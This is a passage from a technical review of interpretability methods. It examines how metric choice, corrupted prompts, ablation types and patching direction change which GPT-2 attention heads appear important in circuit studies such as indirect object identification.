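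The ratio was 4.33 with probability, which makes the last token look like the main site of recall, but 1.22 with logit difference, which makes it look only slightly more important than the tokens before it. With random noise as the corruption, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more than the earlier tokens by probability but less by logit difference. These results concern feed-forward layers, but the arithmetic behind them would apply to attention heads too.

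Probability exaggerates the contrast between strong and weak patches when the right answer starts out unlikely. In the two-answer example, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 adds 0.10 to the probability. Raising it from −4 to 0, twice the increase, adds 0.48, nearly five times as much. A plot of probabilities will therefore tend to show a sharper peak than a plot of logit differences from the same runs, so the sharpness partly reflects the shape of the softmax function and is not purely a property of the model.

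### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, partly because the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a final rescaling step. A head can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference whatever the other heads are doing, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other components have added.

Logit difference also cancels out the effect of heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.40, "John" 0.10 and everything else 0.50. A head that adds 1 to the logits of both names raises "Mary" to 0.58 and "John" to 0.15. This head makes the right answer more probable but leaves the logit difference unchanged, since "Mary" is still four times as likely as "John". Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head, though important, shouldn't count as part of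 the IOI circuit, because it doesn't help the model choose between the names.

This advantage matters only when the corruption or ablation changes the head's output, since otherwise the head scores zero on every metric. Logit difference would be the wrong choice for studying how the model recognises that a name should come next, because a researcher would then want to find this head.

The cancellation also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. With more than two plausible answers, a single comparison can miss a head that suppresses one of the other answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore compares the right option in a multiple-choice question with the mean of all four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly takes the logit of one of ten levels of stated confidence and subtracts the mean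 logit of the other nine.

### Damage that scores as recovery

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make damage to the model look like recovery of the right answer. The corrupted prompt usually makes the model strongly favour the wrong answer, so a patch that breaks the model and pushes it towards treating all tokens alike will lower the wrong answer's logit more than the right answer's.

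Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that a patch damages the model so badly that both names end up with the same logit. The score is

(0 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5

The patch has apparently restored half of the behaviour, although the model can no longer do the task at all.

Whether another metric would detect this depends on the kind of damage. The next table compares a patch that flattens the output across the whole vocabulary with one that leaves the two names tied at 0.5 each. It assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and clean and corrupted runs that put all their probability on the two names. Each figure is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch appears to restore.

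| Metric | Output flat over all tokens | Names tied at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Mary" | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | −2.9 | 0.82 |

Probability and KL divergence show that the first patch is harmful, but they give the second at least as high a score as logit difference does. That may be fair, because a patch that leaves the names tied does remove the misleading information in the corrupted prompt. However, it doesn't supply the right answer, and a researcher couldn't tell this from any one of the three scores alone.

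Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer separately. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, did this with prompts that redefine a word, such as "small means big", and then ask for a synonym for that word. The right answer is "big" and the tempting wrong answer is "tiny". Wang also made a control prompt by replacing "small" with a neutral word, then patched activations from the control prompt into the original at three token positions. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this restored 92 to 106 per cent of the lost logit difference.

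In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the patch scored 92 per cent even though it lowered the right answer's logit by 6.97, because it lowered the wrong answer's logit by 11.05. The right answer's logit also fell in three of the other models, by 1.4 to 1.8, and rose in only one, by 0.17. So almost all of the recovery came from lowering the wrong answer's logit.

These figures don't prove that the patches did damage. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an answer's logit can fall while its probability rises. Log-probabilities would have shown whether the patches made the answer less likely.

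Wang's controls also show that damage doesn't always look like recovery. Patching in activations from unrelated items lowered both logits too, but the average score was below zero in every model. This is probably because the right answer often still leads after a word is redefined, but by less. For one prompt, which defines "doctor" as "forest", the right answer led by 16.78 in the control version and by 8.03 in the conflict version. A patch that erased this lead would score (0 − 8.03) ÷ (16.78 − 8.03), or −0.92. Flattening the output produces a false recovery only if the wrong answer leads in the corrupted run, as it does in the IOI task.

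In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted how often a patch switched the answer. They counted a switch only if the two answers together kept a probability of at least 0.30, which excludes patches that make the model unlikely to give either answer. With this threshold, a random vector of the same length as the real activation switched the answer only about 2 per cent of the time. They did not apply the threshold to their graded recovery score, which is a normalised logit difference and has the same weakness as other logit differences.

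### Trouble with the denominator

Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs makes scores comparable, but it fails when the gap is small. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 1.1 and 1.0, a patch that adds 0.5 scores 500 per cent recovery. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) reports this problem with a score whose values lie close together, so it instead measures whether the model still ranks the right candidate first after the patch. This avoids the small denominator but, like accuracy, misses any effect too small to change whether the right candidate ranks first.

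A prompt that the model gets wrong can also reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", but "John" leads by 1 in the clean run and "Mary" leads by 1 in the corrupted run. A patch that increases the lead of "Mary" to 2 moves the model towards the right answer, but it scores (2 − 1) ÷ (−1 − 1) = −0.5. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a different kind of network, uses the absolute value of the gap to prevent this.

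Dividing by a probability is even riskier. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues measured patches in arithmetic problems partly by the relative change in the right answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment and got an extremely sharp peak. They traced the peak to the denominator, because the right answer had almost no probability in the corrupted run. On such a measure, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 is a gain of 1,000%, while the larger rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is a gain of only 50%.

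### Measuring the whole output

KL divergence doesn't require the researcher to choose a wrong answer, which makes it useful when there is no obvious one. It also penalises any departure from the clean output, including those unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good metric for comparing full outputs, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether a head helps with names in particular.

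KL divergence is also hard to compute accurately when the two outputs are nearly the same, as happens when a researcher disables one minor component in a clean run. It then shrinks with the square of the change, so a component with a tenth of the effect on the output gets about a hundredth of the score. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a widely available circuit-finding program to score the connections between components and compared the results with more precise calculations. They found that rounding errors can be larger than these small KL values.

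At the default precision, the program's score was negative or more than 10 per cent off for 19 per cent of the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. That share was 46 per cent on the date-range task and 59 per cent for the larger GPT-2 medium on IOI. The errors affected tiny scores, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still correct. At half precision, which saves memory, only 38 per cent of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues fixed nearly all of these errors by computing the divergence directly from the logits. Scores were smaller in the larger model, so researchers who use KL divergence on bigger models have more reason to check for these errors.

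Some researchers measure the patched output's distance from the corrupted output instead of the clean one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, points out that a component can then score highly for moving the output away from both. The study instead uses the distance from the corrupted output minus the distance from the clean one. This "directional" measure gave similar results to logit difference.

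The similarity is weaker support than it looks, because the directional version is itself a kind of logit difference. It equals a constant plus the sum, over all tokens, of (P_clean − P_corrupted) × the token's logit in the patched run. With only two possible answers, this sum is the logit difference multiplied by a fixed number, so the directional version would also give the flattened output in the earlier example a score of 0.5.

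### Different meanings of importance

Researchers use all of these metrics to say that a head is "important", but each one gives the word a different meaning.

| Metric | What makes a head important |
|---|---|
| Probability | It makes the right answer more likely, against every other token |
| Log-probability | It changes the right answer's probability by a large factor |
| Logit difference | It shifts the model's preference between two chosen answers |
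| KL divergence | It brings the whole output closer to the clean output |
| Accuracy | It changes which answer comes first |

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the behaviour under study as the change in the chosen metric between the corrupted and clean inputs. Under that definition, a researcher who changes the metric studies a different behaviour. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two metrics that disagree may measure different constructs, and neither has to be wrong. For example, the head that raises the logits of all names matters for producing a name but not for choosing between names.

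Some disagreements are different. The rounding errors are mistakes. Head 11.10 is a mixed case. Its score of −0.022 correctly measures how much it lowered the probability, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head has no negative role because it missed the cut-off. Likewise, a score of 0.5 for a broken model correctly measures the gap between two logits and is misleading only when someone calls it recovery.

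Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. This is good practice, but the metrics all come from the same patched runs. If the patch puts the model in an unnatural state, every metric will reflect it, so agreement between logit difference and KL divergence is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments.

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of measure sometimes matters little. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that KL divergence and a measure based on the model's internal vectors picked out almost the same heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used two measures to select heads in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and also tested the selected heads. The first measure was how far patching the heads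 moved the whole output towards the output the model gives after step-by-step reasoning. The second was how much patching them restored the right answer's lead over its closest rival.

With no heads removed, the model solved 21 of 32 word problems when it reasoned step by step. Removing the heads found by the whole-output measure reduced this to 0, removing those found by the lead measure to 2, and removing random heads to 12. Both measures found heads that the model needs, and a difference of two problems is too small to show which measure is better. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that no single combination of method and metric recovers the full IOI circuit.

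These tests don't settle the matter for large models. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Dura and colleagues used a model less than a tenth of that size.

### Answers longer than one token

The IOI task was designed around single-token names. Real answers are often longer, and researchers commonly score only the first token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for country names that span several tokens. Dura and colleagues measured their patches only at the first token of the final answer, which they list as a limitation.

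Scoring a patch by the first token can count a wrong answer as a success. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies models that have to name the largest of several numbers, and scores a patch by whether the answer's first digit matches that of the number the patch was meant to bring in. Some patches produced answers with the right first digit but the wrong digits after it. If a patch meant to change 586 to 731 made the model answer 786, the patch would count as a success. For its ablations, the study therefore has the model write out the full number. It also separates recovery from a change of answer, because some patches moved the logit difference but almost never changed the model's answer.

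A researcher can instead give the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and score the whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for numbers a model reads from bar charts. It subtracts the total for the wrong number from the total for the right one and normalises the result like a logit difference.

Adding up log-probabilities penalises long answers. A three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores −2.08, lower than the −1.61 of a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2. Averaging per token reverses the order, because the three-token answer then scores −0.69 and the one-token answer still scores −1.61. Wang compared the two methods when measuring how much a word's usual meaning interferes with a new definition. All 11 models showed interference under both methods, but the effect changed sign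 in one of the 44 combinations of model and definition type.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two ways to extend KL divergence to longer answers. One adds up the divergence at each token, assuming the model got all the earlier tokens right. The other compares the probabilities of entire sequences, which takes far more computation because it requires averaging over everything the model might have written before each token. Both measures compare later tokens after the same beginning with and without the patch, so a head that affects only the choice of the first token counts only at that token. If a head matters only after an incorrect beginning, the first measure leaves it out, while the second weights it by how likely the unpatched model is to write that beginning.

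## How the corrupted prompt changes which heads are found

Whatever the metric, an activation-patching score measures a head's part in how the model's output differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which politician is named. It misses components that recognise a political leader, or that prepare the model to output a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect, and the value that replaces a head's output in an ablation similarly affects what is found.

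### Ways to corrupt one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence with the names "John and Mary … John", where the right answer is "Mary". The table shows only the names.

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The identity of one name | Where the model represents that name |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer becomes "John", the name in first place | The identity and position of the right answer |
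| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer becomes "John", still in second place | The identity of the right answer but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and the repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

(Their description of the third corruption doesn't match their example. It describes a change of position that leaves the roles alone, which would be "Mary and John … John". That prompt traces position without identity. But "Mary" is then the right answer in both runs, so there is no gap for a recovery score to close.)

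Even the last corruption misses a head that only signals that some name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, since these narrow down what each component responds to, and broad changes for confirming a finished circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding circuits, separates corruptions that change the answer from those that preserve it, such as paraphrases. Only corruptions that change the answer are suitable for finding heads. The others test whether a circuit's effect persists when the wording changes, and the toolkit logs a warning if someone uses them for discovery.

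### Random noise or another name

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens instead of replacing the tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in their IOI experiment. They either changed the second "John" to "Mary", as before, or added noise to its vector. The noise had about three times the spread of ordinary token vectors. They kept the 500 sentences, the patching and the two-standard-deviation cut-off the same.

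| Class of head | Name replaced, logit difference | Noise, logit difference | Name replaced, probability | Noise, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | None | 3.0 | None | 3.0, and 0.10 with a negative effect |
| Induction | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6 |
| Name movers | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | None |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7 | 10.7, 11.10 |

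The two methods agree on seven heads and differ on one when the metric is logit difference, but they share only four of nine when it is probability. The disagreement that Zhang and Nanda report is real, but on this task it is small under logit difference, the metric they recommend.

Head 0.10 gave the strangest result. It is a duplicate-token head that normally signals the repetition, so restoring its clean output should help the model. Under noise, restoring it made the right answer less likely, and its KL divergence score was also negative and large enough for detection. The effect on logit difference was negative too, but smaller. Zhang and Nanda point out that 0.10 is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy vector directly, and that its usual attention pattern largely disappears. This can't be the whole explanation, because the patch restores the head's clean output. Later components,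 which also receive noisy inputs, must perform worse with the clean output than with the noisy one.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model off distribution, into internal states that did not occur in training. Part of their evidence comes from the name movers, which put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. After a name replacement, these heads behave the same way with the two names' roles switched. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

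The split alone is weak evidence, because a model without information about which name occurred twice should favor neither name, even if everything inside it is working normally. Zhang and Nanda's other test is more convincing. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, so restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean output should repair the answer. After a name replacement it did, with a recovery score of 1.04. Under noise the score was only 0.49, so the noise must also have disrupted something else that the name movers depend on. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

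Noise made the results worse by a larger margin on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to it. With logit difference as the metric, replacement found five heads and noise found eight, with only three heads in common. Four of the five heads found by replacement also appear in circuits that other researchers had found by more elaborate methods, but noise found only two of those four.

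Noise distorts results in inconsistent directions, so its effect is hard to correct for. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in a test of factual recall, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On addition and subtraction problems, the peak was up to four times as sharp with replacement as with noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that noise sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt, since a model can recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

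### Which name to corrupt

Every list in the IOI table omits at least two of the three name movers, although these heads write the answer. Zhang and Nanda found the name movers by corrupting different tokens. They replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with two random names and kept the second "John", as in "Alice and Bob … John".

| Class of head | Second "John" replaced | First "John" and "Mary" replaced |
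|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None |
| Name movers | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Both columns use logit difference, but their lists share only three of nine heads. Changing the corrupted tokens therefore changed the list far more than switching from replacement to noise did.

The circuit explains why. In "John and Mary … Mary", both names are still in the prompt, and only the information about which one to avoid is wrong. Patching one S-inhibition head has a large effect because it can redirect several name movers at once, while each name mover supplies only its own share of the answer. In "Alice and Bob … John", redirecting the name movers no longer helps because the prompt has no "Mary" for them to copy. Only patching a head whose clean output already contains "Mary" can restore the name.

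A researcher who ran only the first experiment might conclude that heads 9.6 and 10.0 hardly matter for the task, while one who ran only the second would miss the whole mechanism for choosing between the names. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn when the prompt allows it.

Other models show the same contrast between changing how a prompt is corrupted and changing what information the corruption removes. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences, which fill in a hidden amino acid by finding an earlier or later copy of the same segment. It compares four ways of corrupting that copy: swapping its amino acids for similar ones, swapping half of them for dissimilar ones, shuffling them, and masking them. The resulting circuits differed in size, but the smallest was largely contained in the others, and each worked about as well under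 another corruption. All four corruptions remove the same information, so this result doesn't show that the choice of what to corrupt is unimportant.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for features linked to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by comparing multiple-choice prompts that elicit the behaviour with prompts that don't. The method found nothing usable when the comparison prompts were ordinary web or encyclopaedia text, because the two sets then also differed in format. On another task, switching to web text produced a list of connections whose overlap with the original list was only 0.07. The steering vectors built from the two lists were still fairly similar, so very different circuits can have much the same practical use.

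### What to put in place of a head's output

Ablation needs no corrupted prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement for the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits the output on a prompt x into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average over some reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is the part that varies from prompt to prompt.

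| Ablation | Replacement | What happens to the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The model loses both |
| Mean | μ | The model keeps the average and loses the variation |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′) | The model gets the variation from another prompt, x′ |
| Optimal | A constant chosen by training | The model loses the variation and gets the least harmful constant |

A head that writes the same "a name comes next" signal on every IOI sentence has a large μ and almost no δ. This head looks important under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation over IOI sentences. If the researcher averages over ordinary prose instead, μ no longer contains that signal, and the head looks important again. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete without the reference set.

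The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths problems lowered performance by 40.6 per cent when they were replaced with zeros and 36.3 per cent when they were replaced with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed the circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The falls in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. However, these circuits also contained whole feed-forward blocks, which made up more than nine-tenths of some circuits, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about heads.

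Neither study tested whether replacing head outputs with zeros would have selected the same heads as replacing them with averages. Both selected the components once and then compared the two ways of removing them. Two methods can show the same damage from removing a whole group and still rank its members differently.

GPT-2 may also be an unusually bad model for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero ablation with mean ablation on individual units, which are much smaller than heads. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, average activations were close to zero, so replacing a unit's activation with its average was nearly the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Much of the evidence that ablation methods disagree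 comes from GPT-2 small, and the disagreement may be milder in other models.

Some disagreements come from programming mistakes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that ablated heads incorrectly. An attention block adds its heads' outputs together, and the program set one slice of that sum to zero, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang compared this with a correct zero ablation in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model had to repeat a sequence of four words. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads.

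The corrected list is also odd, because the task is a simple case of induction but none of the top five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) is an induction head in the IOI circuit. Huang doesn't claim that these heads perform induction and acknowledges that zero ablation may have pushed the model off distribution. Huang didn't run mean ablation, which would have been a natural check.

### Optimal ablation

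Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle which replacement is best. They argue that replacing a head's output can hurt the model in two ways, deletion and spoofing, and that only deletion shows the head was important. Deletion removes information the head was passing on. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with what other heads are passing on.

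Their method replaces the output with the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the head set to a, normal output)

L is a measure of distance between the two outputs, such as KL divergence. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the head's average and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*, because it must be either a single constant or a random draw from several constants, and a random draw can't do better on average than the best constant.

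The method was tested on the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. The standard for comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with three different random names.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
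|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation caused nine times as much damage as the best constant, a*. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing because their definition of importance counts only information that varies with the prompt. A head that always writes "a name comes next" therefore has no importance, since a* can be its usual output. A researcher who wants to know how the model comes to produce a name would call removing this head a deletion, and would want zero ablation to detect it.

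The method is more persuasive on the narrower question of how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one. Mean and optimal ablation both keep the constant message in this case, yet optimal ablation did only a third as much damage as mean ablation. The other two-thirds of mean ablation's damage can't come from losing information about the prompt, because both methods remove all of it.

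The choice of ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson ran an automated search for circuits that would outperform the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, they found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less. They count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-built circuit probably contains the important parts. But researchers use ablation partly to find out how good that circuit is, so its quality is a poor standard for choosing the ablation.

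### The IOI circuit under other procedures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) made small changes to the test in which Wang and colleagues' circuit had kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They describe an ablation by six choices: the size of the parts being replaced, whether to replace a part's whole output or only what it sends to one other part, the replacement value, which token positions to patch, whether the patch destroys or restores the clean behaviour, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. Among seven earlier studies, they found no two that had made the same six choices.

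For the IOI circuit, they varied three of them. Some combinations scored above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others scored below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

- Replacing individual connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole heads.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
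- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that the circuit specifies.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular positions but tested it by replacing whole heads. The test closest to that description gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which Miller and colleagues find worrying.

Details that papers rarely mention also changed the result. Scores rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. The order of the arithmetic also mattered. If, on two sentences, the right name leads by 4 and 1 in the full model and by 3 and 2 in the circuit, averaging the leads first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging those gives (75 + 200) ÷ 2, or 137.5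 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on the real data too.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One is supposed to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left its accuracy at chance, about 33 per cent. Resample ablation gave 0 per cent, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent under resample ablation. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and it would make any circuit that passes on the false signal look worthless.

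These scores are for whole circuits, so they don't show that a single head's score would vary as widely. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes over a hundred heads at once, and small differences in the replacement can add up across them.

### Unstable scores or different questions

These results may mean that the scores are unstable, so that a head's place on a list depends more on the procedure than on the model. Or they may mean that researchers use each procedure to answer a different, well-defined question, but fail to state which one they asked. Miller and colleagues lean towards the second reading and conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

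Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from a tiny transformer that other researchers had converted from a program, so its workings were known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit. Resample ablation leaves the connection out of the circuit, because it replaces the information with an identical copy. An earlier study had scored three circuit-search algorithms that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three were perfect.

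Zhang and Nanda's experiments support the same conclusion. When they corrupted the second "John", heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 passed the cut-off under both corruption methods and all three metrics. When they corrupted the other two names, 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 did not pass under any combination of method and metric. Random error is unlikely to produce such a consistent change in three heads, and the circuit explains why it happens.

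The first reading fits the results where researchers didn't mean to change the question. Averaging over more sentences should give a better estimate of the same quantity, so the score should stabilize, but Miller and colleagues saw it keep rising. Noise and replacement are both meant to remove the start year from "1745 to 17", yet the heads found with each were mostly different. The negative score for head 0.10 isn't a sensible measure of anything about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

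The second reading better explains the largest differences, but if every procedure defines its own question, no score can be wrong, and a label such as "name mover" means only that a head passed a particular test. To avoid this, researchers have to state the question in terms of the model's task and predict how the list of heads will change when the corruption does. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) come close to this in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a study of multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", and they use two such prompts, one that swaps the letter of the correct option and one that swaps its content. They propose that the model first chooses an option and then looks up its letter. If so, the two prompts should pick out different stages of the computation.

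## Patching in two directions and the problem of backup heads

Most of the patching experiments described so far used denoising, in which the researcher inserts a head's clean output into a corrupted run and measures how far this restores the right answer. In noising, the researcher inserts the head's corrupted output into a clean run and measures the damage. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also damage an otherwise intact run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether a head's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A head's output can easily be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse.

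### Two heads in an AND or OR circuit

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a later component combines them to give the model's output. An AND circuit outputs 1 only if both heads do, while an OR circuit outputs 1 if at least one does. Both circuits therefore output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches head A.

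| Circuit | Output after denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Denoising effect | Output after noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The results for B are the same. Denoising one head at a time therefore misses both heads of an AND circuit, and noising one head at a time misses both heads of an OR circuit. (Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion, but their paragraph on noising an OR circuit twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

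In a real model, an AND circuit can arise when one component depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already includes the head's contribution, while the head's clean output can't produce "Prize" without "Peace". An OR circuit can arise when two heads do the same job and either is enough.

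The difference affects programs that search for circuits automatically, since most of them use noising. A program that tests heads one at a time and deletes any the model can do without will find only half of an OR circuit. If it tests A first, it deletes A, because B is still there, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching in both directions and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to "adder" gates, where each input contributes its own share. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, as the paper acknowledges, some adder connections will appear in only one search and be mislabeled.

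### The interaction effect

Real heads seldom behave exactly like logic gates, so it helps to have a measure of how far the two directions disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, take one from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes by which it travels. It uses the output Y, such as the logit difference, from four runs:

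pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

interaction (INT) = NIE − PIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted)

The pure indirect effect is the denoising score before dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and the natural indirect effect is the noising score. The interaction is how much more the head contributes when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt than when it is processing the corrupted one. For a head in the AND circuit it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for a head in the OR circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the output were the average of the two heads, it would be 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and the direction of the patch wouldn't matter.

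Researchers use the term "natural indirect effect" in two ways. Judea Pearl, who introduced the effect in 2001, defined it with everything else held at the baseline, which corresponds to denoising. Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the effect that corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. Readers who see the term in an interpretability paper therefore have to check which run the researchers patched.

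### When the two directions agree

Interaction is normal in a transformer because of the residual stream. Just after a head writes its output, the stream is the sum of that output and everything that arrived by other routes, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. A patch changes the head's output but not the bypass. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so how much the head's output matters usually depends on what the bypass contains.

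Suppose the head's output and the bypass are single numbers, each 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and the later layers square their sum to produce Y. Then Y is 4 in the clean run, 1 in each patched run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If the head's output and the bypass each reach only 0.5 on the clean prompt, the four values of Y are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the interaction falls to 0.5.

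The general result has the same form. The size of the interaction is at most

(change in the head's output) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature of the later layers)

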